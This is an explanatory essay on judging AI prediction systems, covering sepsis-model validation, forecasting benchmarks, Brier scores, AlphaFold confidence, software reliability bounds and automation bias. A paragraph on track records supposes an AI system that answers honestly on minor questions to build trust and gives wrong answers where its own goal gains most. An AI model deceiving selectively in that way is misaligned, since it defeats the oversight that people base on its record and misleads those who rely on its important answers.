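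A later study at the same hospital found that the model's performance depended heavily on the timing of its scores. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes the results for 77,000 adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. When the researchers included every score from a patient's stay, the AUC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 with only those from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model had probably been responding to signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests and drugs they ordered, so its high scores reflected real evidence of sepsis that the doctors already had.

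Epic released a second version in 2022 and reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. This time the reported figures were close to those Wong and colleagues found in four hospital systems, where the AUC was 0.82 to 0.92. It was 0.80 to 0.90 when they compared the model with the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. The old version, running in the background on the same patients, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84.

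The results leave out some patients, however. Epic's software cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria before it could give one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the share of cases the model caught there from 60% to about 42%. An early warning might have added little for people already so ill on arrival, but a hospital that expects the software to catch 60% of its sepsis cases should know that the figure excludes them.

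Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, raised a more serious problem with the usual way of scoring. They examined 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine in the Boston area. Following the usual method of taking one score per stay, they used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who got it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUC was 0.86. But a doctor doesn't know in advance when sepsis will begin, so can't pick out those eight hours.

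When they instead asked, hour by hour, whether a patient's recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, and the number of false alarms for each correct one rose from 6 to 24. Many hospitals mute an alarm for some hours after it goes off, to spare their staff. When they included this muting, the AUC fell to 0.53, because an early false alarm could silence a later, correct one.

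| Who tested | Version and place | What they counted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic | First version | Sepsis that hospitals billed for | 0.76–0.83 |
| Singh and colleagues | First, Michigan | Warnings before clinicians acted | 0.63 |
| University of Michigan | First, Michigan | All scores | 0.87 |
| | | Scores before a blood culture order | 0.53 |
| Epic | Second, three sites | The company's own test | 0.83–0.86 |
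| Wong and colleagues | Second, four hospital systems | One result per stay | 0.82–0.92 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Second, Tufts | One result per stay | 0.86 |
| | | Hour by hour | 0.62 |
| | | Hour by hour, with muted alarms | 0.53 |

The hour-by-hour results at Tufts may be unusually low. Tufts used Epic's general version of the model, while the four systems in Wong's study had all adapted it to their own patients. When Wong and colleagues judged each score by whether sepsis followed within four hours, they got 0.75 to 0.86. Their method differed slightly from the one at Tufts, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from adapting the model.

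### Disputed answers and hidden subgroups

There is no single list of which patients really had sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version against three established definitions. They ran it in nine Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing its scores to doctors, and compared the scores for 198,494 hospital visits with each definition. The AUC was 0.94 with the definition Medicare uses to judge hospitals, 0.89 with the one most common in research, and 0.85 with the one the CDC uses for surveillance. The number of patients counted as having sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition.

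Dutta and colleagues also tested whether the second version still depended on doctors' suspicions. With the research definition, the AUC did not fall when they used only scores from before doctors ordered blood cultures or antibiotics. But it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors also use when they suspect sepsis. Wong and colleagues had found a much smaller drop for the same test, so it is still unclear whether the second version depends on doctors' suspicions.

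A model can also have a good overall score but work badly for some patients. In Dutta's study, about two thirds of visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. Almost none of these patients had sepsis, and the AUC for them was 0.92. For patients who were admitted to the hospital, 10% of whom had sepsis, it was 0.75. The overall AUC of 0.89 partly reflects the model's ability to rank seriously ill patients above people with minor complaints, which doctors can do without help.

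At Tufts, the AUC was 0.86 overall but 0.75 for patients over 69, who accounted for more than half of the sepsis cases. The alarm went off for about a third of the patients over 69 who did not have sepsis, compared with fewer than 1% of those under 34. Testers can find such differences only if each group is large enough. Dutta and colleagues had a group of 1,397 obstetric admissions with a single case of sepsis under two of the definitions. One case is too few for a meaningful AUC, which was 0.80 under one of these definitions and 0.04 under the other.

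### When the system is better than the people who write the answers

Suppose 5% of the reference answers in a yes-or-no test are wrong. A system that is always right will score 95%. A system that makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote the answers will score 100%, although it is right only 95% of the time. Once systems become more accurate than the reference answers, a higher score may therefore mean a less accurate system.

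Testers can look for errors in the reference answers by asking experts to review the questions that the best systems answered differently. If the experts review only those questions, they will miss any errors that the systems and the reference answers share, and their corrections can raise a system's score but never lower it. A fair review should therefore also include some questions on which the systems and the reference answers agree.

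The sepsis studies already have this problem. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a culture and antibiotics, so the study would have counted a correct warning about a patient whom doctors never treated as a false alarm.

Researchers can avoid this by waiting for an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether the patient died within 30 days. This works well for weather forecasts, but in a hospital the prediction may change the outcome. If a doctor responds to a warning and prevents sepsis, the warning looks like a mistake. A warning may also lead a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that make the patient count as a sepsis case, so the model looks better than it is. Running the model silently, as Dutta and colleagues did, avoids both problems. Waiting also takes time. Wong's study, the first large test of the second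 version in several hospital systems, came out more than three years after Epic released it.

Panels of experts are faster. If three experts are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority vote is right 97% of the time:

$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972$$

A vote among three experts may be hardly better than one expert's judgment if all three have the same training and find the same cases difficult. Adding AI models as judges is of limited help. According to the Max Planck Institute's article, they favor their own answers. Statisticians can correct for this with a few human judgments, but if the new system is at least as good as the AI judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgments would.

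Problems with checkable answers have neither weakness. Ding and colleagues describe two systems, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes computer programs and an automatic test measures how well each one works. The test can score a program correctly even if the program is much better than anything the people who wrote the test could write. Physical experiments can also check answers if the measurements are reliable. Researchers reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, had made dozens of inorganic compounds, but others later questioned how it had identified what it made.

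Where problems with checkable solutions exist, they are the best way to test a system that may be better than its examiners. But success on them is weak evidence that the system can do other kinds of work. For example, a model's ability to prove theorems is little evidence that it can predict sepsis. Silent testing and patient outcomes are a better guide to that, though they are slow.

### What to ask about a score

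A hospital thinking of buying such a model should ask which version the seller tested, on whose patients, and which patients the seller left out. The version matters because more than 100 health care organizations were still using Epic's first model in August 2025, according to Wong and colleagues. The hospital should also ask who decided which patients had the condition, and whether the test used scores from before or after doctors began to suspect it. If the seller can't answer that last question, a high AUC is not good evidence that the model will warn anyone in time.

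The hospital can then run the model on its own patients without showing doctors the predictions. The number of sepsis cases matters more than the total number of patients. By Hoeffding's inequality, a hospital needs about 740 sepsis cases to estimate the share the model catches to within 5 percentage points. The University of Michigan had 1,345 cases in four months, so it could collect enough in a little over two months. A hospital a tenth of its size would need about two years, and might do better to pool its results with similar hospitals. Any hospital should also keep scoring the model after switching it on, since its patients and doctors' habits may change.

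A patient may simply want to know how many out of 100 similar people with the same score turned out to have the condition. At Michigan, with the alarm threshold in Wong's study, about 13 of every 100 patients above the threshold had sepsis, and about 2 of every 100 below it. The patient can't tell this from the raw score, because a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. The same score can also mean different things at different hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alarm at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37, so a patient with a score of 30 would have set it off at Michigan but not at Emory.

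## How much trust does a track record earn?

A sepsis score of 60 would mean a 60% risk if about 60 of every 100 patients with that score got sepsis. One way to check whether a system's probabilities can be taken literally is to build a track record by writing them down and waiting for the outcomes.

An AI model that predicts future events cannot have seen the outcomes in its training, which the research group Epoch AI gives as an advantage of scoring models this way. But a track record grows only as fast as events happen. By the time anyone can score a forecast about 2030, a newer system will probably have replaced the one that made it. The questions are also not a random sample, because forecasters can skip the ones they find hard and contest organizers prefer questions that will soon have a clear answer. The margins of error that Hoeffding's inequality gives for random test cases therefore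 don't apply.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. The usual way to score probabilities is one that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If $p_i$ is the stated probability of event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the Brier score is the average squared error:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

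Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose two people forecast rain for the same ten days, and it rains on five of them. The cautious forecaster says 50% every day. The bold one says 90% on five days, and it rains on four of those. On the other five days the bold forecaster says 10%, and it rains on one.

| | Cautious | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 50% on all ten days | 90% on five days, 10% on five |
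| How often it rained | 50% | 80% of the "90%" days, 20% of the "10%" days |
| Squared errors | Ten of 0.25 | Eight of 0.01, two of 0.81 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The cautious forecaster is perfectly calibrated but no help to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a particular day. The bold forecaster is overconfident but still scores better, because the forecasts separate rainy days from dry ones. Statisticians can split the score to show both effects:

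$$0.17 = \underbrace{0.01}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{0.09}_{\text{separation}} + \underbrace{0.25}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The calibration error is the squared gap between the forecast (90%) and the observed rate (80%). The separation is the squared gap between that observed rate and the overall rate (50%). The uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by stating the overall rate every day. The bold forecaster would have removed the calibration error and scored 0.16 by saying 80% and 20% instead.

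Boldness hurts the score of a forecaster with worse judgment. If the bold forecaster had been on the wrong side on four days instead of two, the score would have been 0.33, worse than the cautious forecaster's. Ten days are also far too few to tell overconfidence from bad luck.

### Baselines and missing answers

A Brier score means little without a baseline, because some questions are easier than others. In a city where it rains on 5% of days, anyone can say "5%" every day and score

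$$0.05 \times 0.95^2 + 0.95 \times 0.05^2 = 0.0475.$$

That is much better than the bold forecaster's 0.17, but achieving it takes no skill. A fair test compares the forecaster with a simple rule, such as stating the base rate or copying the price in a betting market, on the same questions.

The record must also include every answer. Someone who gets 50 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and leaves out 40 of the mistakes will appear to be right 83% of the time.

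Even complete records mislead if people hear only about the best one. Suppose 1,024 people answer ten yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin. The expected number who get all ten right is

$$1{,}024 \times \left(\tfrac12\right)^{10} = 1,$$

and there is a 63% chance that at least one person does. That person's next answer is still only 50% likely to be right.

Suppose one of the 1,024 is an expert who is right 90% of the time. The expert has a 35% chance of a perfect record, while the coin flippers will on average produce about one perfect record between them. Someone with a perfect record therefore has only about a 26% chance of being the expert. If that person also gets ten new questions right, the chance rises to more than 99%.

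In spring 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus picked the ten AI forecasting bots that did best on one set of questions and compared them with its professional forecasters on a new set.

### Protein structures and AlphaFold's confidence

Some of the best track records come from biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and biologists want to predict the shape from the sequence. Since 1994, researchers have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP. According to CASP (2026), the organizers release only the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories are about to determine. Assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results. For the 2026 round, CASP17, more than 100 research centers submitted tens of thousands of predicted structures.

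Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 earned many biologists' trust at the 2020 round of CASP, a protein structure prediction contest, with a median accuracy score of 92.4 out of 100. By the 2024 round, predicting the overall fold of a single protein domain was nearly a solved problem. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that the entrants as a group missed no folds. But Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025) found that complicated assemblies of several proteins, and antibodies bound to their targets, remained difficult to predict. For someone designing an antibody drug, the record on antibodies is therefore a better guide than the overall record.

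Agreement among several good methods is weaker evidence than it seems. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, 2025) reports that most methods in the round it covers, especially the more successful ones, used some version of AlphaFold, so they may share its mistakes.

Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories at CASP17, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction engines in parallel and chooses among their results. The news came from the supercomputer center itself, and a first-place ranking doesn't show how accurate antibody predictions have become.

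AlphaFold also states its confidence in each part of a structure, on a scale from 0 to 100. The number predicts how closely that part will match an experiment. In 2021 John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind compared confidence with measured accuracy for 10,795 protein chains and found that on average the two nearly matched:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.997 \times \text{confidence} - 1.17$$

A protein chain that AlphaFold predicted with a confidence of 90 would have an expected accuracy of about 89. Individual chains varied around the expected accuracy, with a correlation of 0.76 between confidence and accuracy. Biologists can use the confident parts of a prediction and disregard the rest, which a single overall accuracy figure would not let them do. However, in 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues found that even some very confident predictions disagreed with experimental data, and they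 recommended treating AlphaFold's structures as hypotheses.

### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasters can build a record quickly because they can check each day's forecast against the next day's weather. Conventional forecasts come from programs that solve the equations of physics, while AI models learn patterns from decades of past weather. In 2023 Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that their model GraphCast beat the main conventional forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on 90% of 1,380 measures. The test used past weather, from 2018, so it was not yet a track record. In February 2025 ECMWF began issuing forecasts from its own AI model alongside the conventional ones, which lets people compare the two on the same days.

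Another DeepMind model forecast the paths of Atlantic hurricanes in real time in 2025. In a preliminary analysis, Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami found that its average error five days ahead was less than half that of the main American conventional model. This is impressive, but the season had only 13 named storms, and forecasts for the same storm tend to have similar errors.

The AI models' track record is weaker for extreme weather. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that ECMWF's conventional model still beat leading AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The AI models tended to predict less extreme values. Record-breaking weather is outside the range of past weather at that place, so a model's accuracy on ordinary days is poor evidence of how well it will predict record-breaking ones, when warnings matter most.

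### AI forecasters and skilled people

Questions about politics, economics and other human affairs are harder to score, because each event happens only once. ForecastBench, a contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with the strongest human competitors, superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. It collects new questions every day from nine sources (*ForecastBench*, 2024), including prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability.

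The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best AI model a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters. By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems, led by one from the company Cassi AI, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The data are consistent with equal skill but don't prove it.

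The superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, on different questions. The institute adjusts scores for difficulty but acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new human round for fall 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls the human scores a frozen baseline. The objection is fair, although the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster on the selection effect: "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance."

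ForecastBench also shows why a baseline matters. On questions taken from prediction markets, competitors see the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis with public code, compared 527 entries with that price and found that 442 did significantly worse. None did demonstrably better once the analysis corrected for the number of tests.

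The contest converts Brier scores to an index on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it, so most of their apparent skill came from the market. They would have scored higher, about 70.9, by just copying the price.

Cassi's system scored 5.7 points above the copying line, and the superforecasters scored 4.7 points above it. Dominus argues that these two should be tested separately, without the correction, because other people had already singled them out. In such a test, chance is an unlikely explanation for either lead. The argument holds for the superforecasters, but the institute had singled out Cassi because of its high score on largely the same questions, so luck could still explain part of its lead.

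Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions at about the same time. For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages:

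| Season | Bot team's average score | Did the professionals clearly win? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 means that the ten best bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. By summer 2026 the difference was about 0.3%, far too small to rule out chance. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so a person who picks a bot without checking its record can't expect professional quality.

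Bots also held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August. But in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who himself works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. The best AI forecasters now seem to be about as good as skilled people on questions like these, but there is still little evidence that they are better.

### Records without a failure

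A long record without a failure can seem more reassuring than it is. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined what people can conclude about a program that has run for $T$ hours without failing. Suppose it fails at random, at an unknown but constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. If the rate is $\lambda$, the chance of getting through $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. An observer who at first considers every rate equally plausible should therefore weight each rate by $e^{-\lambda T}$ after seeing the record. Averaging over the rates gives the chance that the program runs for another $t$ hours without failing:

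$$P(\text{no failure for another } t \text{ hours}) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\; T e^{-\lambda T}\, d\lambda = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

If $t = T$, the chance is one half. For a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing, the formula gives:

| Further hours | Chance of no failure |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

By the same formula, a year without a disaster gives a 98% chance of avoiding one for the next week but only a 1% chance for the next century.

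Designers of passenger aircraft have to keep catastrophic failures below one per billion hours. This is reasonable, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. But an observer with no other knowledge would need to see a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years of operation for one machine, to have even odds of seeing another billion without failure.

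Running many copies of a program adds hours to its track record faster, but it also adds hours in which a disaster could happen. If 1,000 copies get through a year without a disaster, the chance that they get through another year is one half. Tripling the number of copies for the second year lowers that chance to one quarter.

People usually know something about a system before testing it, and a different starting assumption changes these numbers. Littlewood and Strigini reply that such changes cannot close a gap of several orders of magnitude. In one of their examples, a user wants a 50% chance that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only 1,000. The user essentially has to believe the system is that reliable before the test begins. Good reasons for that belief have to come from something other than the test, such as a simple design or long experience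 with very similar systems. A proof about the software can also help, but it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may leave out something that matters in the real world.

### When a record stops applying

A system's track record is weaker evidence after an update. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair, which most models of software reliability assume will work, can also introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this can make the program. They see no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

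A developer's earlier successes are only weak evidence about a new product. If every one of a developer's $n$ products has met its target, and an observer knew nothing beforehand about how often the developer succeeds, the chance that the next one will is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

After ten successes out of ten, the estimated chance that the next product will succeed is 92%. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new product is like the old ones.

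A track record on one kind of question may also fail to carry over to another. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, discusses conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if a certain party wins an election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Causal questions are harder still, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the other party had won. The institute's researchers study causal questions with a strategy game, because they can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on.

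Forecasts about AI itself have been unusually poor. According to Alexander, top forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes, before the end of the year. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September. One such miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and repeated errors in the same direction are much harder to explain by chance.

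A good record also gives little protection against a source that would gain more from one wrong answer than it would lose in reputation. Suppose a financial adviser expects a good reputation to bring in $500,000 in future fees. If one piece of bad advice would bring in $1 million, the adviser would profit from it even if everyone found out. A longer record of honest advice on small investments doesn't help, because a dishonest adviser would also be honest about those to protect the future fees. The same would be true of an AI system that pursued its own goal and could tell which answers mattered most to that goal. In such cases, people need another way to check the important answers.

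### Kontorovich's prolific author

Even a track record that carries over describes the source as a whole, so it doesn't show which answers are wrong. In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Kontorovich (2025) asks readers to imagine an AI system that writes 100 mathematics papers a day, 99 of them correct. He would not rely on it, because he would have to read all 100 papers to find the flawed one, and might still miss it.

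The problem grows when mathematicians build on the papers. If a result depends on 100 of them, and their errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are correct is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

If a result depends on 100 papers that each have a 99% chance of being correct, and their errors are independent, all 100 are correct only about 37% of the time. The result may still be true when a paper is wrong, because experts may be able to repair that paper or do without it. More results would also be unaffected if the errors clustered in a few topics. But a mathematician who trusted each paper because of the 99% record would be far too confident in results that depend on many of them.

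A tool that generates proofs can be useful to mathematicians without being perfectly reliable, though Kontorovich thinks any error rate above zero makes it unusable, even at 99.999% reliability. At that level, a result resting on 100 independent papers would be fully supported 99.9% of the time, and mathematicians already build on human papers that contain errors.

He anticipates this comparison and replies that readers can judge human papers by signs such as the quality of the writing, whereas papers from a single AI source all look equally trustworthy. This is a good reason to want a way to tell the AI's papers apart. The AI could help by reporting a well-calibrated confidence in each paper, as AlphaFold does for each part of a protein, so that readers could check the most doubtful papers first.

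Kontorovich would prefer an AI that wrote only ten papers a year but supplied a formal proof with each, as long as he could read the formal statements himself. When he wrote this in September 2025, mathematicians were producing new results faster than anyone could formalize them. AI has since become fast enough at formalization that mathematicians may not have to choose between many papers and verified ones.

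## Do people rely on machine predictions when they should?

Whether a machine's advice helps or harms people depends partly on whether they use it when it is right and notice when it is wrong. Psychologists and computer scientists have therefore studied when people take such advice. In some of their best-known experiments, people abandoned good algorithms, and in others they accepted wrong answers they would not have given on their own.

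### Following and overriding advice

Appropriate reliance means following a source when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. People can fail at this in two ways:

| | Person follows | Person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Machine is right | Appropriate | Under-reliance |
| Machine is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate |

Nobody can follow all of a machine's right advice and override all of its wrong advice, because people don't know in advance which advice is wrong. They can only try to override wrong advice more often than right advice.

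Suppose two doctors each judge 100 yes-or-no cases with the help of a program that gets 90 of them right:

| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | 84 | 84 |
| Overrides right advice | 6 | 6 |
| Follows wrong advice | 9 | 2 |
| Overrides wrong advice | 1 | 8 |
| Agreement with the program | 93% | 86% |
| Final accuracy | 85% | 92% |

Doctor A misses nine of the program's ten errors and would have been right more often by accepting every answer. A hospital that tracked only agreement would still prefer Doctor A, who follows the program 93% of the time.

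Agreement also includes cases in which the person would have given the same answer anyway. To exclude these, researchers ask people to answer before they see the advice, then look at the cases where their answer differs from it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, with 46 physicians in dermatology and an AI assistant called CORA, which looks up medical literature and cites its sources. Each physician answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer.

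When CORA was right and the physician was wrong, the physician switched to the right answer 64% of the time (110 of 171 cases). When CORA was wrong and the physician was right, the physician kept the right answer 65% of the time (31 of 48). Overall, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But the counts imply that CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have been more accurate if they had always followed it.

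### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether people stop using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In the first study, 361 people played the part of business school admissions officers. They read real applicants' test scores, work experience and other details, then predicted the percentile each applicant had reached among classmates. A statistical model also predicted these percentiles from the same data.

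Three groups of participants first went through 15 practice cases and learned the true results. One group saw how well they had done, another saw how well the model had done, and the third saw both. A fourth group skipped the practice. All participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus, which was $1 for each of ten forecasts within 5 percentiles of the truth.

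The model's forecasts were more accurate than the participants', with an average error of 22 percentiles compared with 27. Yet people who had seen the model's results chose it less often than people who had not. They also rated their confidence in it lower, at about 2.5 on a five-point scale compared with about 3.1. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly reduce their confidence in themselves.

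Dietvorst and colleagues ran four more studies with about 2,000 people. In two of them, participants ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, and their errors were almost twice as large as the model's. In another study, participants chose between the model's forecasts and another person's. Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of practice forecasts saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, although in one study the difference could be due to chance.

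Some of the lost confidence was justified. In the larger airline study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to get about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got about 6. People who had seen it perform expected 15 or 16, which was closer but still too high. Their mistake was preferring their own forecasts, which got only about 2 exactly right.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid an algorithm that would do better than the alternative. Seeing an algorithm make errors can reduce reliance on it only modestly. In the larger airline study, among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect forecasts, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

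### Algorithm appreciation

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer advice from an algorithm. Their participants made an estimate, received a number as advice, and could then revise the estimate. The weight a person gives the advice is the share of the distance they move toward it:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

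Someone who first guesses 140 pounds, receives the advice 160 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 50%.

Logg and colleagues gave all participants in each task the same advice, an average of many people's estimates. They told some participants that it came from other people and the rest that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, since averaging is a simple algorithm.

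| Task | Participants | Weight if "from people" | Weight if "from an algorithm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 30% | 45% |
| Predict songs' places in the charts | 215 | 21% | 37% |
| Predict how someone would judge a possible date | 286 | 26% | 38% |

Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the dating task, and the researchers wrongly expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

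People can prefer an algorithm's advice and still give it too little weight. In another experiment, participants learned that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, while the algorithm had combined the estimates of 314 people. The best policy was to move their own estimates halfway toward the person's and all the way to the algorithm's. Participants moved 24% of the way toward the person's estimate and 34% toward the algorithm's, so they favored the algorithm but fell further short of the best weight for it.

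### Why the experiments disagree

Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make any mistakes, whereas some of Dietvorst's had. Logg and colleagues point out that those of Dietvorst's participants who hadn't seen the model's results preferred its forecasts to their own or were indifferent. People seem fairly willing to use an algorithm at first but quickly lose confidence when it errs. This makes it harder to earn trust with an honest track record, which has to include the errors.

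People are also more reluctant to give up their own judgment than someone else's. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task with 403 people, none of whom saw any results before choosing. Eighty-eight percent chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, and 66% chose it over their own.

Expertise can make people less willing to take advice. Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 national security professionals, who made forecasts more often in their work. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it came from an algorithm or from other people, so their forecasts were less accurate than those of members of the public who had received the algorithm's advice.

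Whether people rely on algorithms also depends on the task. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite experiments in which people hesitated to use algorithms for medical decisions and for tasks that seemed subjective. Logg's song and dating tasks also involved taste, but participants were predicting other people's preferences instead of choosing for themselves. The reluctance about medicine may be weaker than those experiments suggest. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalyzed one of the medical studies and found that people preferred the human only when the two had equally good records, and preferred the AI when they knew it had done better.

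Giving people some control over the result can reduce aversion. A later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), found that people will use imperfect algorithms "if they can (even slightly) modify them". Small adjustments can't do much damage. If the admissions officers could change each of the model's forecasts by no more than 2 percentiles, the average error could rise from 22 to at most 24, which is still lower than the 27 they managed alone.

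### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, where pilots sometimes trusted an automated system over their other instruments. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey covered aviation, medicine and the military, and attributed the bias to how people divide their attention. A pilot with many things to watch has good reason to spend less time checking a system that rarely fails, but is then less likely to notice when it does.

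Doctors have made similar mistakes for years. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of the cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists with 50 mammograms and suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system look credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

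The radiologists had given those first ten answers too much weight. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, ten correct answers can't rule out an error rate of about one in four, which is far too high for reading mammograms. The later error rate of 30% was also artificial, and a real product that was wrong that often would probably lose its users' trust.

People also defer to bad advice when they think it came from another person. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues, who gave people reading medical images advice written by humans but labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the readers less accurate whether it was labeled as human or AI.

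### A trial with planted errors

Researchers have begun to test whether doctors notice when a language model's fluent advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate the models' answers critically.

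Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o, ordinary medical references, both, or neither. Half of the physicians received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from then graded the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

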